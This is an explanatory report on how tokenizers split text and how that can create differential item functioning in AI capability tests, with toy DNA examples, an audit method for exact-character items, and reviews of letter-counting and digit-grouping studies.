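# Tokenization as a source of item-level bias in AI capability tests

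## How tokenizers cut text, and when a test item is biased

Before a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens. The model handles each token as a single unit rather than reading letter by letter. Tokens range from a single byte to a whole word or more. Developers use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can be split differently for two companies' models.

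This probably matters little for most questions. It may matter more in dangerous-capability tests, which AI companies and government institutes use to estimate whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Some of the questions, or "items", in these tests depend on exact letters, digits, DNA sequences or chemical strings. If a tokenizer makes such strings harder to read, the models that use it may look less capable than they are. Direct evidence from hazardous tests is scarce, and the tokenization experiments described below all used harmless tasks such as spelling and arithmetic.

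Suppose two models have learned the same molecular biology, including that the "amber" stop codon, one of three triplets of letters at which a cell stops building a protein, is TAG in DNA. An examiner asks each model how many times the amber codon occurs in the string GTAGCATAG, counting from any starting letter. The correct answer is two. Model A, whose tokenizer passes on one letter at a time, answers two. Model B receives the string as G, TAG, CAT and AG, and answers one because it counts the TAG that is a single token but not the one split across CAT and AG. Model A therefore scores higher in biology, even though both models have learned the same biology.

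### Byte-pair encoding

Tokenizers are usually built with byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from a data-compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. Byte-pair encoding removed this limit by building rare words from smaller pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in most of today's models, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte.

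In a toy example, the training text contains thirteen words: CAT five times, AT four times, TAG three times and GAG once. The text uses only four different bytes, for A, C, G and T, and these form the starting vocabulary. The program counts every pair of adjacent tokens within the words, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The words afterwards |
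|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + T | 9 | AT | C·AT, AT, T·A·G, G·A·G |
| 2 | C + AT | 5 | CAT | CAT, AT, T·A·G, G·A·G |
| 3 | A + G | 4 | AG | CAT, AT, T·AG, G·AG |
| 4 | T + AG | 3 | TAG | CAT, AT, TAG, G·AG |

The developer decides when to stop. Four merges give this toy a vocabulary of eight tokens; Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256.

The tokenizer cuts a new text by breaking it into bytes and applying the merges in the order it learned them. GTAGCATAG starts as nine letters. The first merge joins the only A that is followed by a T, and the second adds the C in front to make CAT. The third merge forms AG in two places. The fourth joins a T to the first AG but not to the second, because the T before the second is already part of CAT. The result is G·TAG·CAT·AG, which is what Model B received. These cuts reflect how often a few words appeared in the training text, not any biology.

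The order of the merges affects where the text is cut. If the merges for AG and TAG came before the other two, the same string would come out as G·TAG·C·A·TAG, with both codons whole. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives a similar example in which the string abcd, with a space before it, becomes a·bcd if the merge of b and c comes first, and ab·cd if the merge of c and d does. The same problem occurs in real vocabularies. The German word Rathaus ("city hall") consists of Rat and haus, but *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tokenizer built mostly on English joins t and h very early. After that it cannot produce Rat·haus, even with both halves in its vocabulary.

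A byte-pair tokenizer always cuts a given text in the same way, and the result is the text's canonical tokenization. Any other sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary that joins back into the same text is non-canonical. In Meister and colleagues' notation, *h* is the tokenizer, *g* is the function that joins tokens back into text, and the segmentations of a string *s* are all the token sequences **v** for which *g*(**v**) = *s*. The canonical one is *h*(*s*). The eight toy tokens allow 21 segmentations of GTAGCATAG, 20 of them non-canonical, and the number generally grows exponentially with the length of the text.

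### Rules for digits and spaces

Most tokenizers split the text by a fixed rule before any merging. Merges never cross these splits, so the rule limits which tokens can form, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains. Most rules split at spaces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "New York", which therefore cannot become a single token however often it occurs.

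Tokenizers have separate rules for splitting digits, and these vary. The rule for OpenAI's GPT-4o splits digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, whereas the older GPT-2 rule had no limit on group length. *TokEval* (2026) contrasts the left-aligned scheme, which cuts 1234567 into 123·456·7, with a right-aligned one that follows place value and cuts it into 1·234·567. Under the left-aligned rule, 1234567 and 234567 have no token in common, though they share six digits in a row. The rule alone doesn't determine which digit tokens a tokenizer has. Some tokenizers in *TokEval*, built with a method other than byte-pair encoding, ended up with only the ten single digits in their vocabulary even though the rule allowed groups of three.

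Tokenizers split even the number 100 differently. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), it is one token for Llama 3, three for Gemma and Qwen, and four for Mistral and Phi, whose tokenizers put a space token in front.

Outsiders have to infer where the tokenizers of some commercial models cut text. Anthropic's counting service returns an estimated number of tokens but not their boundaries. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 for two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, taken as the digits of a forty-digit number were added one at a time. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth, as it would if the tokenizer grouped digits in threes from the left. A space before or after a number took its own token. For example, "3333 pears" used one more token than "3333pears".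 The counts don't rule out a segmentation that changes as the string grows. Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, uses one token per digit.

### How a model learns to spell

The model never receives the letters inside a token. As Altıntaş and colleagues explain, the vocabulary assigns each token an integer, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. If the toy tokens A, C, G, T, AT, CAT, AG and TAG are numbered from 0 to 7, Model B's input is 2, 7, 5, 6. The pair 5, 6 doesn't show that the text contains a T, an A and a G in a row. To find that sequence, the model must have learned from other text how tokens 5 and 6 are spelled.

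Models do learn a fair amount about how their tokens are spelled. Sato and Sasano trained a small model on web text, then tested whether a classifier could tell from a token's vector alone if the token contained a given letter. The classifier was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much better on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) than on those of seven or more (62.3%). To find where the knowledge came from, they replaced the letters of the training text at random, which left no language to learn from. Accuracy was still 58.2% with byte-pair tokens, but 50.0% when whole words served as tokens. So some of the spelling information comes from the merge rules themselves, which affect which tokens can stand next to each other. Spelling conventions, grammar and the links between a word's form and its meaning also contribute.

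Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four mid-sized open models to spell out single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of them without error and Amber 6.7B 58.86%, but each model was tested on tokens from its own vocabulary, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In the three models with larger vocabularies, the first letter could be identified from the token's vector more than 80% of the time, and each later letter less often. The models reconstructed the rest in later stages of their computation. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes making this reconstruction unnecessary by averaging each token's vector with a second one computed from its bytes, but standard models don't include this second vector.

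Recent models can also make errors when copying text exactly. In one experiment in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Haiku 4.5 was shown a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and had to repeat it without the spaces. It made at least one error in 55% of its copies. The experiment had a different purpose and did not trace the cause of the errors.

### Constructs, invariance and differential item functioning

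Whether Model B lost its point unfairly is a question for psychometrics, the study of how tests measure what they should. In psychometrics, a test's construct is the knowledge or skill its makers want to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) applies this idea to an AI safety benchmark. Its starting point, that a higher score shows more of the construct only if the construct drives the answers, also holds for capability tests. The intended construct in the codon question is knowledge of molecular biology.

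A fair item has a property called measurement invariance. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, define it for groups of people. With a model family (models from one line of development, which usually share a tokenizer) in place of a group, and an item scored right or wrong, the definition becomes

P(correct | θ, family) = P(correct | θ) for every level of ability θ.

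The equation means that models of equal ability have the same chance of answering the item correctly, whatever their family. When it fails, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that groups matched on ability still differ in their chance of answering correctly.

A gap in raw scores between two groups of models can come from a real difference in ability, which psychometricians call impact, or from DIF. In an invented example, two families have ten models each. Models strong in biology answer the codon question correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, whatever their family. Family A has eight strong models and family B has three, so A averages 78% and B 48%. The item works identically for both families, so the 30-point gap is impact. In a second example, all twenty models are strong. Family A always reads the string correctly and scores 90%, while family B misreads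 it half the time, scores 30% when it does, and averages 60%. The gap is again 30 points, but it is DIF because the models have equal ability. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing models of equal ability. Ability can't be observed directly, so statistical methods for detecting DIF have to estimate it, usually from the answers to a set of items.

Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain DIF with a second skill that the test's makers did not intend to measure. For example, word problems in a mathematics test also require reading. They measure a mixture of the two skills in fourth graders, some of whom read below their grade, but mostly mathematics in fifth graders who read well. DIF therefore needs two conditions: the item must draw on the unintended skill, and groups matched on the intended skill must differ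 in the unintended one. For the codon question, the second skill is reading characters through tokens. The first condition fails if the question omits the string and just asks which triplet is the amber codon, and the second fails if family B has learned the spelling of its tokens thoroughly. So an exact-character item, one whose answer changes if the model misreads or miswrites a single character, may show a tokenizer effect but does not have to.

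### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Finding DIF does not establish its cause. Stewart and colleagues say this about their own results. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reports lasting item-by-family effects in ordinary benchmarks, but does not treat them as proof that the items are unfair or that the model family itself causes the effects. DIF in an item like the codon question has at least three possible causes.

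A model that has learned a codon and its notation can still fail an item because the tokenizer's cuts hide the letters. Zheng and colleagues showed this kind of effect by changing only the cuts. Llama 3.1 8B normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, and it answered 36.5% of a set of ten-digit additions and subtractions correctly. When the digits were grouped from the right, it answered 70.2% correctly. Its letter-counting accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received single characters. This is strong evidence, since what the model had learned could not have changed between runs. But it doesn't show that finer cuts always help. Across 20 general benchmarks, random non-canonical cuts lowered scores by amounts that varied by model. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, while OLMo 2 7B kept only 73.1%.

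A model may also be unfamiliar with the notation. Biologists write the amber codon as UAG in RNA and TAG in DNA. A model that has mostly seen the RNA form may know what the codon does and still fail to look for TAG. Familiarity with the answer can matter too. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by McCoy and colleagues that models do better when the correct answer is a common string.

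The model may instead fail because it doesn't know which triplet is the amber codon. In that case the item has measured biology knowledge as intended, and the lost point should count in the biology score.

All three can produce the answer "one", and models in the same family can share all three. Meister and colleagues note that developers often reuse one tokenizer across sizes and versions, as Google did for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. But models from one developer also tend to share training data and methods. Altıntaş and colleagues call it "fraught" to judge the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by comparing the two models, because the models also differ in data, training time and architecture. They trained fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and training budget, which an evaluator of commercial models cannot do.

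Follow-up questions can partly separate the possible causes. If the model cannot name the amber codon when asked in words, it lacks the knowledge. If it can, but still miscounts when the question spells out TAG, segmentation becomes a more likely cause, and so does a simple weakness at counting. Putting spaces between the letters of the string changes the notation as well as where the tokenizer cuts it, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation.

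### When a tokenizer effect is bias

Even a proven segmentation effect is not bias in every test. Borsboom and colleagues treat "bias" and "DIF" as synonyms, while Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, reserves "item bias" for DIF that arises from a feature of the item that is irrelevant to the ability of interest. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing models, because the evaluator must then specify the ability of interest.

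The same item and the same answer can show bias in one test but not in another, depending on the construct. If the construct is knowledge of molecular biology, reading letters through tokens is irrelevant to it, and an item that Model B fails for that reason is biased against B's family. If the test is about checking and editing DNA sequences accurately without tools, handling characters is part of the construct. Model B's miscount then reflects a real weakness, and the item is not biased merely because a tokenizer caused it, just as an eye test is not biased against people with poor eyesight.

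Deleting every item that a DIF analysis flags would therefore be a mistake. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire that measures height, with the item "I would do well on a basketball team". Women agree more often than men of the same height, because people compare themselves with others of their own sex. The item shows DIF, but it still carries information about height, provided the analyst models this comparison.

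In dangerous-capability tests, the construct could also be what a person can accomplish with the model's help. That person may have ordinary software that counts letters without error, so whether Model B's weakness should count in the score depends on how much exact character handling a real attack would require of the model itself.

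## Finding the items whose answers depend on exact characters

An evaluator can start looking for tokenizer effects by auditing the test, which doesn't require running a model. The evaluator sorts the items by how much their answers depend on exact characters, then records how each tokenizer splits the strings in the character-dependent items. The audit identifies items where a tokenizer could plausibly matter, which may be a small part of the test, but it can't show that an item is biased.

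### Three classes of item

The examples in the table use EcoRI, a restriction enzyme (a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence). It cuts the sequence GAATTC between the G and the first A.

| Class | Example | If the model misreads one letter |
|---|---|---|
| Prose item | What does a restriction enzyme do? | There is no string to misread |
| Loose-string item | Is CAGAATTCCGTGAATTCA a piece of DNA or RNA? | The answer is still DNA |
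| Exact-character item | Into how many pieces does EcoRI cut the linear DNA CAGAATTCCGTGAATTCA? | The answer can change from three to two |

Ordinary biology tests commonly include items whose answers depend on exact characters. *Aviary* (2024) describes several kinds in SeqQA, a set of questions about DNA and protein sequences. These include counting the fragments left after an enzyme cuts a piece of DNA and predicting the protein sequence a gene produces.

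Loose-string items are harder to recognize because they can look as technical as exact-character items. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reprints a question from ChemBench, a chemistry test, that asks for a valid SMILES string (a molecule written as a line of characters) for a compound with a long systematic name. OpenAI's o3-mini seems, from its reasoning, to have found the answer by elimination, without working out in detail how the atoms connect. Elimination is possible when the other options are obviously wrong. If one of them differed from the right answer by a single character, the question would be an exact-character item, so the auditor has to read the options as well as the question.

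An item's class also depends on how it identifies its subject. *ChemInsight* (2026) gives the example of quinine, which a question can identify by its common name, its systematic name, a drawing or a SMILES string. A question about what quinine treats is a prose item if it uses the common name, even if it also includes the SMILES string, because a reader can ignore the string. The auditor can check this by deleting the string and seeing whether an expert could still answer.

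Many items test other skills besides handling exact characters. *ChemInsight* found that its own SMILES questions often also required several steps of reasoning, and added separate questions that each test a single skill. By contrast, each of the 65 tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) asks for a plan for assembling pieces of DNA, based on real sequence records, and a simulator runs the proposed laboratory protocols. The best of eight systems, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. That score alone doesn't show how many failures came from poor planning and how many from a wrong letter. An auditor should put such a task in the exact-character class if any necessary step depends on exact characters, and note which step.

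### The one-character test

To tell loose-string items from exact-character items, the auditor changes one character of the string and works out, without using a model, whether the correct answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a similar idea, contrast sets, which are small, expert-made changes to a test input that also change the right answer.

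A single random change can miss an item's dependence on exact characters. The 18-letter string in the table allows 54 single-letter substitutions, three at each position. Of these, 36 destroy one of the two GAATTC sites and reduce the number of pieces from three to two. The other 18 fall outside the sites and leave the number at three. In a string of a thousand letters with two sites, almost any random substitution would leave the answer unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly classify the item as loose-string. The auditor should therefore change the characters that decide the answer, or use a script to try every substitution. Scripts suit this kind of item well. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), a test of counting and locating letters in words, uses tasks chosen so that a simple programming function can answer them.

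The test should include insertions and deletions, since models can also skip or repeat a letter. EcoRI cuts the example string into pieces of 3, 9 and 6 letters. An extra C between the two sites lengthens the middle piece to 10 letters but still leaves three pieces. This error would change the answer to a question about the lengths of the pieces, but not to one about how many there are.

In some items, exact characters matter only in the answer. One prompt in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* gives a molecular formula and laboratory measurements and requires the model to write only the SMILES string. For such items, the auditor changes one character of the correct answer and checks whether the grader would still accept it.

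### What to record for each tokenizer

For every exact-character item, the auditor records four measures under each tokenizer in the comparison.

**Token count** is the number of tokens in the string, which depends on the tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in the Fuyu model's tokenizer and nine in those of the early Llama models.

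**Characters per token** is the number of characters divided by the number of tokens. One 28-letter word has 7.0 characters per token with Fuyu's tokenizer and 3.1 with early Llama's. The auditor should calculate the ratio for the string alone, because an average over the whole question mostly reflects its English prose. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers and found that the highest and lowest ratios differed by about 100% for the digits of pi, but only by 20 to 50% for essays, code and most other text.

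**Target token length** is the length of the token that holds the character in question. Uzan and Pinter define it for tasks such as finding the first "e" in "cheese". It has no single value when an item concerns the whole string, as in counting the different letters in a word.

**Boundaries inside the unit** is the number of token boundaries inside the sequence that matters, such as a restriction site. The auditor should also note whether the two ends of the unit coincide with token boundaries. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) made a closely related measurement in *DNAChunker*, counting the tokens that covered each of 32 kinds of short functional sequence in the human genome. A byte-pair tokenizer built for DNA split them into 2.47 tokens on average, while cutting the genome every six letters gave 2.32. The learned merges therefore followed the functional units no better than arbitrary cuts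 did. These figures come from specialized DNA models and don't carry over to chatbot tokenizers.

### GAATTC under two toy vocabularies

The measures are easiest to see on the string from the table, CAGAATTCCGTGAATTCA, with two invented tokenizers. The letter vocabulary contains only A, C, G and T. The merged vocabulary starts from the same four letters and applies six merges in this order:

1. A + T → AT
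2. T + C → TC
3. T + G → TG
4. G + A → GA
5. AT + TC → ATTC
6. GA + ATTC → GAATTC

The letter vocabulary cuts the string into 18 single letters. The merged vocabulary produces

C·A·GAATTC·C·G·TG·A·ATTC·A

The first site has become a single token. At the second site, the third merge joins the G to the T before it, so the G can't form GA and the last merge can't happen. The two sites are identical in the text but share no tokens.

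| Measure | Letter vocabulary | Merged vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 18 | 9 |
| Characters per token | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Length of the token holding the G of the first site | 1 | 6 |
| Length of the token holding the G of the second site | 1 | 2 |
| Boundaries inside the first site | 5 | 0 |
| Boundaries inside the second site | 5 | 2 |
| Ends of the first site that match a boundary | both | both |
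| Ends of the second site that match a boundary | both | right end only |

As with the amber codon, a model that recognized sites only by the GAATTC token would miss the second site and answer "two pieces". Asking for the length of the middle piece is harder, because it also requires placing the cut inside the GAATTC token, with five of the six letters to its right.

The number of token boundaries inside a site is hard to interpret alone. The letter vocabulary has the most, five in each site, but it hides no letters because each letter is its own token. Boundaries are more of a concern when tokens are several letters long or when a token crosses the edge of the unit, as TG does.

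Neighboring text also affects how a site is tokenized. Changing the T before the second site to a C leaves the answer at three pieces, but the merged vocabulary then produces GAATTC as a whole token in both places. The auditor therefore has to tokenize the complete prompt as the model will receive it, including quotation marks and line breaks, because tokenizing the site alone would give one token and miss the problem.

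### When the tokenizer is closed

Some commercial tokenizers can be inspected. OpenAI publishes *tiktoken*, a library that splits text into the same tokens as the models it covers. Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* documents a function that returns the text and ID of each token for Gemini models. The function splits "What's the longest word in the English language?" into eleven tokens, including separate tokens for "What", the apostrophe and the "s". Cohere's *Tokenize* describes a similar service, which splits "tokenize" into "token" and "ize".

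Even with these services, the auditor should run the actual items and save the output with the date and model name. Google Cloud's page has two sample outputs for the sentence above, both labeled Gemini 2.5 Flash. They split the text into the same pieces but give different ID numbers, so they can't both have come from the same tokenizer.

Anthropic's counting service does not show token boundaries, but Anthropic's *Token counting* states which models share a tokenizer. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same tokenizer as four earlier models, so one set of counts applies to all six.

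The total also includes tokens that the service adds around a message. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reconstructs Claude's counts, gives "hello, world" a total of 10 tokens for both Claude 3 and Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude 3, 3 of these are text tokens and 7 are added tokens. For Opus 4.8, 4 are text tokens and 6 are added tokens. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss this difference. If the number of added tokens is fixed, subtracting the count of a shorter message from that of a longer one removes them.

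Counting a string's tokens after each added character gives further clues. Under the merged toy vocabulary, CAGAATT takes five tokens and CAGAATTC takes three. This drop proves that the new letter caused earlier pieces to join, but it doesn't show which ones, because C·A·GAATTC and CA·GAA·TTC would both count as three tokens.

The way Claude's tokenizer groups digits is a real example of this ambiguity. *Watermark Claims Under Test* found token counts consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, which would split 12345 into 123·45. *ctok* groups from the right and splits it into 12·345. The two schemes give the same token count for a number of any length. *ctok* reproduced the recorded counts for all 250 documents in one held-out set of program code, but its documentation states that the boundaries it prints are only one of the possible splits with the lowest count.

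In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr tried to observe token boundaries directly. They asked Claude 3 to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network, because Anthropic was then sending replies one token at a time. The method depends on replies being sent this way, and it captures the tokens the model writes, which may differ from those it reads.

An auditor can record the token count and characters per token for a closed tokenizer, but should enter "unknown" for the two measures that need token boundaries. Uzan and Pinter left out commercial models whose tokenizers they couldn't access. An auditor comparing capabilities usually can't drop a leading model for that reason, but can still run the re-encoding tests described later, which don't require knowing the original boundaries.

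### How the audit can mislead

An item with a high token count is not necessarily difficult. The letter vocabulary needs twice as many tokens as the merged one for the same DNA, but it gives the model every letter. In Uzan and Pinter's results, token count was only weakly related to errors. The audit measures describe the form in which a model receives an item, and test results are needed to determine whether any of them predicts failure.

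Models also write in tokens, but not always the canonical ones. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, gave open models news articles with some words in brackets and told them to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote the original word again in different tokens. "Unbelievable" went in as one token and came out as un·bel·ievable, and "HIV" became H·IV. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a change of tokens for a change of word. A model could fail to replace a word for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't settle that, but it does show that an auditor can't infer the tokens of an answer from its text. For items that require an exact string, the auditor can record the canonical tokenization of the correct answer, but only as an estimate of the tokens the model will write.

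Some errors look like misread characters but come from mismatched numbering. *Aviary* notes that SeqQA questions number the first letter of a sequence 1, while the software tools supplied to the model number it 0. A model that doesn't convert between the two will be off by one position, whatever its tokenizer. The auditor should record the numbering convention for every item that asks for a position.

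The string may also never enter the prompt. *LABBench2* (2026), a newer version of the test that SeqQA belongs to, supplies sequences inline in the prompt, in a file, or by having the model retrieve them from a source. If the model passes a file straight to a program that finds restriction sites, the tokenizer never splits the sequence, so the four measures don't apply. The audit therefore needs a column for the delivery method, and for file and retrieval items the measures apply only to any part of the sequence the model reads or writes itself.

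## Letter and number items

Researchers have studied tokenizer effects most closely on harmless tasks with letters and numbers, such as counting the letters in a word or adding long numbers. Many of these tests required the model to answer immediately. When large models can spell a word out or calculate step by step, most of their letter errors disappear, although some tasks remain difficult. The evidence on digits is older and more limited.

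### CharBench

Uzan and Pinter built *CharBench* to find out which features of a word correlate with a model's errors. They sampled 175,000 strings from a text dataset, balanced across lengths from four to ten characters, and used them in four kinds of question. Two kinds involve counting either the occurrences of a given letter in a word or the number of different letters the word contains. The other two ask for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence, numbered from 0.

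Uzan and Pinter tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral 7B. They prompted each model to reply with only the final number. Overall accuracy ranged from 34.7% for Mistral 7B to 70.7% for GPT-4o. They then calculated how strongly several properties of the word correlated with a correct answer. The table shows these correlations averaged over the seven models. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

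| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer (count or position) | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | n/a |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | n/a |
| Find the first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

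The number of tokens hardly predicted errors. Counting errors depended more on word length and how often the letter occurred, and they increased with both.

On the two tasks that involved locating a letter, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy was more closely related to the length of the token holding the letter than to any other property, with correlations of about −0.25. The weaker models did not all follow this pattern, and on average the position of a first occurrence predicted errors better than token length did. Even for GPT-4o, token length accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

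Hiraoka and Inui's spelling experiment suggests why long tokens could cause errors. All four models wrote the first letter of a token correctly more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily for later letters but was still above 70% at the fifth.

### Why these correlations don't compare tokenizers

*CharBench* compares different words under the same tokenizer, but an evaluator comparing model families needs to know how a model would do on the same word if its tokenizer split it differently. A correlation across words can greatly overstate or understate the effect of that change.

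Suppose a model makes errors on 30% of words whose tokens contain several letters, regardless of how many tokens each word has. If every word in the test has such tokens, accuracy is 70% for words of two, three and four tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token count is then zero, even though splitting the words into single-letter tokens might remove all the errors.

If a second model's errors depend only on word length, they will still correlate with token length, because longer words tend to contain longer tokens. An eight-letter token, for example, doesn't fit into a six-letter word. Splitting the same words into different tokens would not change this model's errors. Word frequency can create a similarly misleading correlation, since byte-pair encoding tends to give common words longer tokens. A model trained with another tokenizer would also have learned different things about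 spelling, and comparing words can't show what they would be.

### Earlier experiments on both sides

Uzan and Pinter started from a disagreement among earlier studies, some of which changed how the letters were presented to the model. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) found the largest effect supporting tokenization as an explanation, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They asked GPT-4o mini to count a letter in random strings made up of two different letters, such as a and b. Some strings ran the letters together, while others separated them with spaces, commas, or commas and quotation marks.

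| Counting the letter a | Letters run together | Each letter in quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters, step by step | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters, step by step | 2.0% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters helped most when the model also counted step by step. On the longer strings, counting step by step without separators made the result slightly worse, perhaps because the model was counting letters it had misread. Uzan and Pinter object that separators lengthen the input and make it unlike the text a model saw in training. Both changes should lower scores, so they don't explain the gain. But separators might help a model keep its place in the string as well as identify the letters, and this experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

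Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *StringLLM*, also blame tokenization for models' errors on string operations. They tested 1,511 kinds of operation, such as returning the first 29 characters of a sentence. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 45.3% without special prompting. The low score shows that these operations were hard for models, but not that tokenization was the reason.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) concludes instead that the main problem is counting. It tested eight models on counting every letter in 10,000 words. Depending on the model, errors had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.30 with the number of tokens, but 0.45 to 0.72 with the number of repeated letters. Models also did about equally badly whether a letter appeared twice in one token or once in each of two tokens. This comparison has the same limitation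 as *CharBench*, however, because in both cases the model had to know the spelling of multi-letter tokens.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, forced the word in question into single-character tokens, and letter counting did not noticeably improve. This counts against tokenization as the main cause, but models rarely see ordinary words in this form during training, and the unfamiliarity may have canceled out the benefit of visible letters. By contrast, in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's letter-counting score by seven points.

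Some errors happen after the model has worked out the letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on letter-counting questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A simple classifier could often recover the correct count from the models' internal activity, but later layers made that answer less likely. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. A tokenizer that exposed every letter would not necessarily fix these errors.

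*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) similarly found that models counted random strings in a list more accurately than items that took about a quarter as many tokens. The random strings were also more distinctive, so the result doesn't prove that extra tokens are harmless. In another test, where each item was several words long, Qwen 32B answered "12" for 85% of the eleven-item lists.

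Letter tasks combine several skills, and tokenization seems to affect some more than others. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, adding spelling information to a model's token vectors improved its score on finding the letter at a given position by 5.9%, but the model scored zero on writing words backwards with or without the change. Evaluators should probably be more suspicious of items about a character's position than of items about character counts.

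### Digit groups and carries

The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits can matter as much as the group size. The example below adds 6482750 and 5917640.

| | Grouped from the right | Grouped from the left |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 6·482·750 | 648·275·0 |
| Second number | 5·917·640 | 591·764·0 |
| Sum | 12·400·390 | 124·003·90 |

When the tokenizer groups digits from the right, each token of the sum comes from the tokens directly above it plus any carry. The last pair gives 750 + 640 = 1390, so the model writes 390 and carries 1. The middle pair gives 482 + 917 + 1 = 1400, so it writes 400 and carries 1 again. The first pair gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12.

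With groups from the left, the middle pair gives 275 + 764 = 1039, which leaves 039 and a carry of 1. The first pair then gives 648 + 591 + 1 = 1240. This has four digits, but the first token of the answer can hold only three, so the model has to write 124, move the final 0 into the next token, and shift all the remaining digits along by one place. The model also writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry from the middle pair before it writes the first token, which would otherwise be 123.

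This problem affects many current models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent open models and newer versions of Llama have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, encountered the problem when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. The part that read digits from the model's internal activity had serious trouble when they lined numbers up from the right, as people do on paper, but it worked once they lined them up from the left, as the tokenizer does.

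### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how digit grouping affects addition in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models grouped digits in threes from the left. Adding commas, as in 6,482,750, forced the tokenizer to group them from the right. Each model saw eight solved examples and then added numbers of seven to nine digits. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The main test had 90 problems, so the gains were 20 and 13 more correct answers.

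The gain does not seem to come from the familiarity of commas in ordinary text, because spaces, periods, dollar signs and number signs in the same places worked about as well for GPT-3.5. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more computation. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse put separators between groups counted from the left, which added tokens without changing the grouping. This did not help and often lowered the score.

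The errors also fitted this explanation. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did well with left-to-right groups when the sum was as long as one of the numbers being added, but its accuracy fell to 8.25% when the sum had an extra digit, as in the example above. In nearly all of the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made little difference. Accuracy fell because the groups were misaligned, which happens when a final carry makes the sum longer.

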